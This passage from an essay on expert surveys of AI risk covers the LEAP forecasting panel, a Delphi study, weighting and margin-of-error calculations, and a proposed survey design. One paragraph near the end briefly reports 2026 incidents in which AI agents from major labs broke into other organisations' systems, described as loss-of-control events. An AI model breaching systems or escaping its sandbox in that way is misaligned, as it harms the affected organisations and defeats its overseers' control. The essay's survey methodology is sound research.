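The Institute could learn a lot by questioning the same 22 people again. AI has changed enormously since May 2023, and if the two groups' estimates haven't, short-term evidence probably matters even less to them than they thought.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel answers a new set of questions roughly once a month, and the Institute plans to continue it until 2028. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 towards it.

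The Institute sought out prominent people in four fields rather than sampling at random. In late 2025 the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, mostly at top-20 institutions. Only 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions for comparison. The public group consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier studies, so even after weighting, its members may be more thoughtful than the public at large.

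In the first three waves, the public expected less AI progress than the experts in 71% of comparable forecasts and more in 21%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they didn't, the experts tended to expect more progress. The experts' fields made little difference. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. This suggests that the mix of professions on the panel has little effect on its forecasts of progress, but LEAP's groups might still differ widely on danger, as Müller and Bostrom's did.

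*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) separates disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty, which surveys usually mix up. Each accounts for roughly half of the variation in the forecasts. A survey that collects one number from each person would record perfect agreement between two experts who answer "2050", even if one means "between 2045 and 2055" and the other means "I have very little idea".

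The panel first repeated a question in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. Members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' average had risen by 0.20 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' average had risen by 0.39 to 7.89.

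Individual answers changed more than those small averages suggest. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Two separate surveys would have shown only a slight rise. Some of the movement may be noise, since people rarely give exactly the same answer twice even when their opinion hasn't changed. The Institute could measure this noise by repeating a question after a week or two, before much has happened to change anyone's mind.

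### What the panel expects from AI

In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, members estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, defined as more than a tenth of the world's population dying within five years. They also estimated this chance for a world in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The scenario figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and the others from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). All are the experts' medians.

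| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 5% in the last column is not directly comparable to ESPAI's similar median, because the questions differ. LEAP's is about killing a tenth of humanity, which is a lower bar than extinction, but ESPAI's also covers permanent disempowerment, which might not kill anybody. Because LEAP's question is about deaths, it is even further than ESPAI's from the question of whether AI will be friendly. LEAP's scenarios are still useful because they separate how fast AI will improve from how dangerous it would then be.

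The panel thinks smaller disasters are quite likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The public gave only 35%. Superforecasters gave the highest figure, 70%, although nearly all the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were superforecasters.

The Institute now also puts such questions to AI models. The best of these matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. In September, the median forecast of four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, two to three times the experts' figures.

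The tenth wave, apparently the latest with published results, covered benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 is 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. Yet the forecasters expect life satisfaction to stay almost flat in either case.

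Many, if not all, of the same people answered both waves, so the Institute can check whether those who expect the greatest benefits also expect the greatest danger. In ESPAI, many respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A panel can show whether that pattern holds when people consider benefits and dangers a month apart and in concrete terms.

### Three anonymous rounds

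The Delphi method is an older way of questioning a group repeatedly. Experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. This is meant to let people learn from each other's arguments without deferring to whoever is most famous or talks the most.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people from its own list and through recommendations, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 apparently came through a public self-nomination form and outreach in professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

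In the first round, in September 2025, participants rated whichever of 24 kinds of risk they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies take "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions. They also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. In October they saw histograms of everyone's ratings and the anonymized written reasons, and could change their answers. They did the same in November with the October results.

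Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. They rated dangerous capabilities highest, at 21.5%. Misalignment, the category closest to unfriendly AI, got about 17%, falling to 9% with pragmatic precautions. On average, then, these experts expect such precautions to roughly halve the risk from misalignment, which fits "achievable with work" better than "impossible". But the question covered only the next five years, and someone who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable could give the same answer if they expect it to arrive after that.

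These percentages are far higher than LEAP's 0.3% by 2030, mostly because Saeri and colleagues used a much lower threshold for "catastrophic". Theirs was one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy, while LEAP's was the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. They also report means, while LEAP's figures are medians. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns that the 24 risk categories overlap and may affect each other, so their percentages can't be added up to get a total.

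### Dropouts and pressure to agree

Panels lose members between rounds. In the Delphi study, 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. That is a good retention rate, and naming many participants as co-authors probably gave them a reason to stay. LEAP requires a much longer commitment. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, and the 264 experts and superforecasters who could be compared in the eighth wave were about two-thirds of the membership in late 2025.

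Dropouts can make a panel appear to move toward agreement. Suppose 60 of 100 panelists think alignment is achievable and 40 don't. If 10 of the first group leave and 20 of the second, perhaps because they are tired of being outnumbered, the majority grows from 60% to 71% without anybody changing their mind. Researchers can correct for this by measuring change only among people who answered every time, as the Institute did with its 264, and by publishing the first answers of those who left.

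Members who stay may also drift towards the majority. Anonymity protects them from pressure to agree with famous colleagues, but a histogram of the panel's answers can still show them that they are alone at one end. The Delphi study also had an opposite effect, because the organisers filled in each person's previous answers in advance, which made keeping an answer easier than changing it. Organisers could measure the pressure to conform by showing half the panel only the arguments and the other half both the arguments and the histogram, then checking whether the second half's answers converge more.

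Saeri and colleagues declared consensus only when at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median on the five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly at the median. They applied this strict rule to vulnerability and responsibility but not to the probabilities of harm. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

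The rule itself partly creates that contrast. When the median is 5 on a scale that ends at 5, about half of the answers must be 5, which nearly meets the 60% requirement. A median of 3 can occur even when very few people choose 3. The experts may well agree more about extreme cases, but the rule exaggerates the difference.

The experts showed little sign of forced agreement about priorities. Each chose three top concerns out of the 24, and the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence that experts can resist pressure to agree, since its participants argued for weeks and still disagreed almost as much as when they began.

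### What the 23% meant

The Institute's launch announcement for LEAP said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panelists had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP members would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of what had happened.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one member is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so spectacular that everybody calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both should answer 23%, but the first sees practically no chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid, while the second sees a 23% chance.

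After readers pointed this out, the Institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It maintained that the mistake didn't affect its main findings. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that many members probably misunderstood the question too, because it was long and complicated. If so, some of the answers may be probabilities, and there is no way to tell which.

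The Institute's odd wording was sensible because votes can be counted, so the forecast can be scored without an objective measure of "rapid" progress. In the eighth wave, the Institute asked a better question, which was how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%, and this figure is an actual probability. The result still depends on who is on the panel at the time of the vote. If the sceptics have left by then, a larger majority will agree that the same AI systems are AGI.

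### Checking forecasts against events

In November and December 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

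One reader pointed out that the result rested on 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The earlier leading models had each solved only one, but a different one, so together they had already solved three. The jump in what AI as a whole could do was therefore smaller than the scores suggest, though still far beyond the forecast.

The panel continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares the panel's forecasts, including Todd's own, with events. Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so the conclusion in the title isn't disinterested. Most members expected AI to need until the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% success, but it did so in the spring. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annual revenue by the end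 of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Only 23% of the experts had thought that AI would master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030, but it scored 94% by September 2026. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on growth or employment yet.

Probabilities need a different kind of check, since neither outcome proves a 60% forecast wrong. A common method is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the solution holds up, the median expert scores (1 − 0.6)²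 = 0.16. The most confident quarter, who gave at least 81%, score 0.04 or less, and the least confident quarter, who gave 30% or less, score at least 0.49.

The 2022 tournament has produced a longer record. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-term questions had answers, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public, but they underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters underestimated it most. Superforecasters' good record in geopolitics is therefore a weak reason to prefer their low estimates of AI risk to the experts' high ones.

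The panel's errors don't show that the most alarmed experts are right. Most of these AI questions test whether progress would be faster than people expected, so someone who is simply enthusiastic about AI would do well on them. None tests whether a very capable system does what people want. The errors still matter for the panel's own estimates of risk. Its members think a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. If they have been underestimating how likely rapid progress is, their overall estimate of 5% should probably go up.

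### Predicting colleagues' answers

Asking experts to predict each other's answers can be very informative, although LEAP's question about the 2030 vote was confusing as a forecast of AI progress. In the 2022 survey of language-processing researchers that included a question about a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, respondents gave their own view of each controversial statement and then estimated how many respondents would agree with it.

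The biggest surprise was about scaling. Respondents expected nearly half of their colleagues to believe that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Many doubters apparently overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in scaling, though part of the gap could also come from believers being less likely to answer the survey. This method measures what researchers think of each other's views, not whether those views are right, and developments since then have favored the believers in many ways.

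A survey on friendly AI could use the same method. Suppose 15% of researchers think advanced AI can never be made friendly, but on average researchers guess that only 3% think so. People who hold the view would then be keeping quiet, perhaps for fear of looking like cranks. If the average guess were 40%, a few loud pessimists would be making the view seem more common than it is. Either mistake can affect what people believe as well as what they say. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own members would change their minds.

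Predictions can even encourage honesty. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at MIT, proposed a scoring system called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Everyone answers a question and predicts how others will answer, and then earns points for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted:

points = log₂ (share who gave the answer / average share predicted for it)

Suppose 40% of researchers answer that friendly AI is impossible. They predict that 30% of respondents will say so, while everyone else predicts 15%. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 20%, so "impossible" is twice as common as predicted and earns log₂ 2 = 1 point. "Possible" gets 60% of the answers, compared with a predicted 79%, and loses about 0.4 points. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

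The system works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A researcher who believes that friendly AI is impossible will usually think this view is more common than her opponents think it is. She therefore expects the average prediction of its share, which includes theirs, to be too low, so she expects to earn the most by giving her real opinion. This holds only if she expects others to be honest too, and if there are enough respondents that her own answer barely affects the share giving each answer.

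For surveys about friendly AI, experts' predictions of their colleagues' views are probably more useful than the points. An anonymous questionnaire already removes most of the reason to lie, and a few dollars won't convince a frightened employee that it is anonymous. Scoring also can't bring in people who never opened the survey. But an extra question about colleagues' views takes only half a minute, and researchers may find the answers more surprising than the survey's main result.

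## Estimating the share in each camp

Organisers who have collected honest answers from several groups still have to combine them. A group's share of the answers rarely matches its share of the population, so simply counting the answers can give a misleading total.

Suppose they want to know what share of 30,000 experts think that no amount of work could make advanced AI friendly. All the numbers here are invented:

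| Group | People in the population | Answers | Hold the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading machine-learning venues | 20,000 | 300 | 10% |
| Technical staff at frontier laboratories | 6,000 | 200 | 5% |
| Researchers who have published on controlling AI | 1,000 | 200 | 25% |
| Philosophers and social scientists who study AI | 3,000 | 150 | 20% |

Of the 850 people who answered, 120 hold the view, which is 14%. That is too high, because the researchers on control gave almost a quarter of the answers but are only 3% of the population. To correct this, the organisers multiply each group's share of the population by the camp's share within the group, and add up the results:

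0.667 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.033 × 25% + 0.1 × 20% = 10.5%

This *weighted share* has a margin of error. For one random sample of n people, of whom a share p hold the view, the margin is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of random samples give a result within this distance of the true share. For several groups, where w is a group's share of the population, it becomes:

1.96 × √(sum over groups of w² × p(1 − p) / n)

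In the example, the margin is 2.4 percentage points either way. The authors account for about 86% of the sum under the square root, because they are the largest group. Doubling their answers would cut the margin to 1.8 points, while doubling the answers from researchers on control would barely change it. Those extra answers would still help anyone interested in that group, whose own margin is 6 points.

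These margins don't cover non-response. In ESPAI, 47% of respondents gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance, with a margin of 2.7 points. But without an assumption about the 85% who didn't answer, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 92%.

### Means, medians and shares

According to Field, Yampolskiy puts P(doom) at 99% and LeCun puts it at effectively zero. The mean of their estimates is about 50%, which is far from both.

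Two large groups can have the same mean estimate but very different shares of worried people. In a profession of 100 people who all give catastrophe a 10% chance, the mean and median are both 10%. In another profession of 100, where 90 people say 1% and ten say 91%, the mean is also 10% but the median is 1%. If the worried camp is everybody who says at least 10%, it includes all of the first profession and a tenth of the second.

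Readers who want to know how many experts hold a position need the share who hold it. A mean is more useful to a government that wants a single probability and has decided to weight every expert equally. The median describes a typical respondent and hardly changes with a few extreme answers, so it can completely hide a small camp.

Medians are also harder to combine. If the authors' median is 5% and the laboratory staff's median is 10%, the median for both together lies between those figures, but calculating it requires the individual answers. Means and shares can be combined by weighting them, so organisers should publish them for every group even if they prefer the median in their summary.

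### Field's respondents with different weights

How a survey weights each group of experts can change its apparent conclusion. Field's respondents rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

Leaving out the people who did other work, the respondents were about 72% academics, 18% industry and 10% safety researchers. Those weights give:

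0.72 × 3.27 + 0.18 × 3.57 + 0.10 × 1.57 = 3.15

Weighting the three groups equally gives 2.80. The midpoint of the scale is 3, so depending on the weighting, a journalist could use the same answers to report that AI experts lean towards calling the risks overstated or that they lean the other way.

Neither set of weights describes AI researchers in general. The first reflects whom Field happened to reach, including the fellows of one safety programme. The second gives safety researchers, a small group, as much weight as all of academia. If safety researchers made up 1% of AI researchers, and the balance between academics and industry were the same as in the sample, the average would be 3.31. Safety researchers would have to make up about 19% to bring the average down to 3.

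Even whether the two groups' averages, 3.15 and 2.80, fall on opposite sides of the midpoint of 3 is uncertain. Ratings across the whole sample had a standard deviation of 1.19. If the ratings in each group varied about as much, and the group sizes inferred earlier are right, the margin of error is roughly 0.3 for the first average and 0.4 for the second, so both ranges include 3.

Organisers should decide which population the estimate should describe, count the groups in it, and take the weights from that count. If nobody has a reliable count, they should publish the result under several plausible sets of weights.

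### The main surveys side by side

The table shows the main surveys of experts side by side. Quotation marks show original wording, which can be hard to determine. Karanam gives the UCL team's question as "What worries you most about AI?", but the team's paper has "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which gives respondents less room to name a second worry.

| Survey and population | Fieldwork | Answers | Response rate | Question | Result |
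|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: four groups of AI experts | 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Probability that the long-run effect of human-level machines is "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | Mean 18% |
| Bensinger: people working on long-term AI risk | May 2021 | 44 | About 38% | Probability of a drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | Median 30% |
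| AI Impacts (ESPAI): authors at six AI venues | October 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 respondents | 15% | Probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the ..." | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts (ESPAI): the same authors | October 2023 | A random subset | 15% | How hard the alignment problem is compared with other problems in AI | 57% harder or much harder |
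| UCL: authors of AI papers in over 90 countries | Summer 2024 | 3,718 of 4,260 respondents | About 4% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment or control |
| Pew: authors and speakers at AI conferences, living in the US | August–October 2024 | 1,013 | 12% | Likelihood that AI causes major harm to humans within 20 years | 20% extremely or very likely |
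| Field: mostly academic AI researchers | Published 2025 | 111 | 10% | "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% agree |
| Saeri and colleagues: specialists in AI governance and risk | September–November 2025 | 272 | 20% of those invited, plus volunteers | Probability that misalignment has a catastrophic outcome within five years | Mean about 17%, or 9% with precautions |
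| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP): a panel of prominent experts | May–June 2026 | A standing panel of about 340 experts | Not applicable | Probability that AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Averaging the last column would be a mistake because the surveys covered different disasters over different periods, and only a few had anything like a random sample.

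### What the results say about each position

Surveys have asked most directly about the view that AI will stay a controllable tool. Among Field's respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. ESPAI asked instead how hard alignment is, and 13% considered it easier or much easier than other problems in AI. These figures suggest that a substantial minority holds this view, but they don't measure its size, because someone can expect AI to be a tool and still think that building it safely will take decades.

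The evidence for "achievable with work" is only indirect. The 57% in ESPAI who called alignment harder than other problems presumably include most people who hold this position, but also those who think alignment is impossible. Saeri and colleagues' participants expected sensible precautions to roughly halve the risk from misalignment over five years, so on average they think effort helps. Bensinger's 30% also concerns AI failing to do what its deployers want, but it comes from 44 people who had already chosen to work on the problem.

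No survey in the table asked whether making advanced AI friendly is *impossible*, but ESPAI gives a rough upper bound. If everyone who thinks alignment has no solution called it "much harder" than other problems in AI, at most 21% of those who answered could hold that view. The real share is probably well below this, since "much harder" is also a natural answer for people who expect success after a long effort. The bound could still be too low, because a sceptic who thinks several other problems in AI are impossible too might not call alignment "much harder".

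None of the organisers offered "the question is badly posed" as an answer. The 5% of ESPAI respondents who said alignment isn't a real problem come closest to that view, but some of them may have thought alignment would be easy.

The remaining results in the table measure how much harm people expect, so they can identify some very worried experts but can't show which camp the others are in.

### The survey reported in November 2026

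Sandle reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The article's summary omits the organisers, sample, response rate and question, and no published survey with a known design seems to match the result. It may come from a careful survey of thousands of researchers or from a poll at a single event about AI risk, so it is not in the table.

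The wording alone could change the estimate substantially. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls of American adults from 2026. The share who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%, and every pollster had worded the question differently. Some of the spread presumably comes from differences in dates and methods, but a gap of 22 points is large enough to turn a minority of researchers into a majority.

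The difference between "more than half" and ESPAI's 2023 result, in which 35% of respondents chose slower progress, doesn't show that researchers have come to favor slower progress. AI Impacts asked which speed would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Someone could choose the current speed in answer to that question and still choose "slow down" in a survey about policy.

Even a well-designed version of the November survey would not show how many researchers think AI can be made friendly, because someone who is confident about alignment may still want a slower pace to protect jobs or prevent cyberattacks.

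In Field's survey, views on AGI policy were related to beliefs about control. People who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the claim that an off switch is always enough, compared with 1.8 among those who wanted nobody ever to build AGI. But support for fast development does not always indicate confidence in alignment. In the UCL results, according to Tech Brew (2025), researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than others to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry.

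### Results after 2023, and how quickly they age

ESPAI is still the largest source of researchers' estimates of extinction risk, and its latest published results come from October 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and Grace described the results as "coming soon" in an AI Impacts FAQ of 31 October 2025. The organization's blog listed nothing newer in May 2026, and the results still appear to be unpublished. In December 2024 the blog published a reanalysis of the 2023 data with new charts and open-source code, which makes it easier for outsiders to try other cut-offs and weights.

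Other researchers have noticed the gap. In a July 2025 forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for surveys from 2024 or 2025 that resembled ESPAI, and could name only two older ones.

AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September. These events bear directly on whether people can control AI, but the surveys in the table predate most of them. Even LEAP's ninth wave closed on 10 June, before most of these events and two days before the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models.

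The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran into this problem with a 2026 survey of national security leaders. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili points out that the loss-of-control incidents all happened after the survey closed, and is sure they would have influenced the results. That is plausible, but it isn't obvious which way the incidents shifted the views of AI researchers. Some may have concluded that control is harder than they thought, while others may agree with LeCun that the companies just used leaky sandboxes.

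Earlier surveys suggest that opinions about timing change faster than opinions about danger. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI. Grace and colleagues report that, from one round to the next, the combined forecast for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the forecast for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. But the mean answer to the general question about extinction rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for loss of control fell slightly. If that pattern has continued, the old estimates of danger may be closer to current opinion than the old forecasts of timing are.

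It may not have continued, since one year is a short period. The field has also changed. ESPAI's list was of people who had published in 2022. Many of the young researchers on such lists have since finished their degrees, and newcomers have joined who chose the subject after seeing what chatbots could do. A survey today could give different results even if nobody from 2023 had changed their mind.

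### A complete design for a new survey

The following design would estimate the size of each camp for about $200,000 in payments, plus staff costs. For comparison, ESPAI's $50 payments would have come to about $139,000 if every 2023 respondent had accepted one.

The organisers would sample the four groups in the example at the start of this section, using public criteria fixed in advance. They would also count the people in each group, since the weights depend on group size. A weighted total must count each person once, so the organisers need a rule for assigning anyone who qualifies for two groups, such as placing them in the smaller one.

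**Sample sizes.** They would invite 3,400 people at random:

| Group | Invited | Answers, if 25% respond | Non-respondents to follow up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors | 1,200 | 300 | 200 |
| Laboratory staff | 800 | 200 | 50 |
| Researchers on control | 800 | 200 | 50 |
| Philosophers and social scientists | 600 | 150 | 50 |

A 25% response rate is higher than ESPAI's but realistic for a ten-minute questionnaire. Inviting laboratory staff at random would require the companies' cooperation. Without it, the organisers would have to recruit through personal contacts, and should then publish that group's results separately and exclude them from the weighted total.

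The core of the survey would be the model questionnaire's five questions. Two of them, on whether people could make advanced AI friendly and how much extra work that would take, determine an expert's camp. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked people for their "current best guesses", and similar instructions would help here, because experts who aren't sure might otherwise leave the percentages blank.

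A random half of the authors would begin with ESPAI's general extinction question in its original wording, so that the organisers could look for a change since 2023. Everyone would then rate at least six statements about AI, such as Field's about tools and off switches, and say how much they had read about the subject. Near the end, they would answer a policy question that lists "slow down" and "stop" separately. Finally, they would say which camp they think they belong to.

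**Grouping.** The organisers would publish a rule for sorting people before they saw any data:

| Camp | Answers |
|---|---|
| AI stays a controllable tool | People could, or probably could, make it friendly, with almost no extra work |
| Achievable with work | People could, or probably could, make it friendly, with some extra work or a lot |
| Impossible | People couldn't make it friendly, or no amount of work would be enough |
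| Badly posed | The respondent chose this answer to either question |
| Unclassified | Any other combination, including "probably not" and "no view" |

They could then split the "achievable with work" camp into those who give the first systems at least a 50% chance of being friendly and those who don't. This would separate Russell's optimism from Yudkowsky's view that humanity is running out of time.

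Latent class analysis of the ratings would be a check on the rule, and 850 answers are enough for it. The organisers should compare models with one to six camps and test whether opinion is a continuum instead. If the statistical groups don't match the rule, they should report both results, not just the one that looks better.

**Follow-up.** Two weeks after the last reminder, the organisers would randomly select the 350 non-respondents in the table above and offer each $500 to answer only the two questions that determine their camp. They would telephone people who ignored the e-mail. This stage would use most of the money and is the most likely to fail, since Müller and Bostrom got answers from only three of the 28 people they pursued.

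The whole survey should take no more than two months, and the organisers should record the date of every answer. If an AI system does something alarming partway through, they can compare the answers given before and after it. A year later, they could question a random half of the respondents again, along with a new sample.

Suppose the original 850 respondents answer as in the first example, so that 10.5% of them, after weighting, consider friendly AI impossible. Three-quarters of the invited experts are missing, so the published range, which assumes nothing about how they would have answered, is 3% to 78%.

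Now suppose that 90% of the people in the follow-up reply. Of the 200 authors, 10 say that friendly AI is impossible, as do 2 of the 50 laboratory staff, 8 of the 50 researchers on control and 10 of the 50 philosophers and social scientists. For the authors, the lowest possible estimate combines the quarter who answered at first with the three-quarters who didn't, and assumes that nobody who ignored the follow-up holds the view:

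0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 5% = 6.25%

The same calculation for every group, weighted by population, gives 7.6%. If everyone who ignored the follow-up does hold the view, the total is 15.1%. Including the margin of error widens the range to about 6–18%.

The organisers would publish that range, with a separate range for each group. They could add a best guess of 8%, which assumes that the people they never reached resemble those who answered the follow-up. If only 60% of the people in the follow-up had replied, the range would be at least 30 percentage points wide, and the organisers should report that the survey couldn't settle the question.
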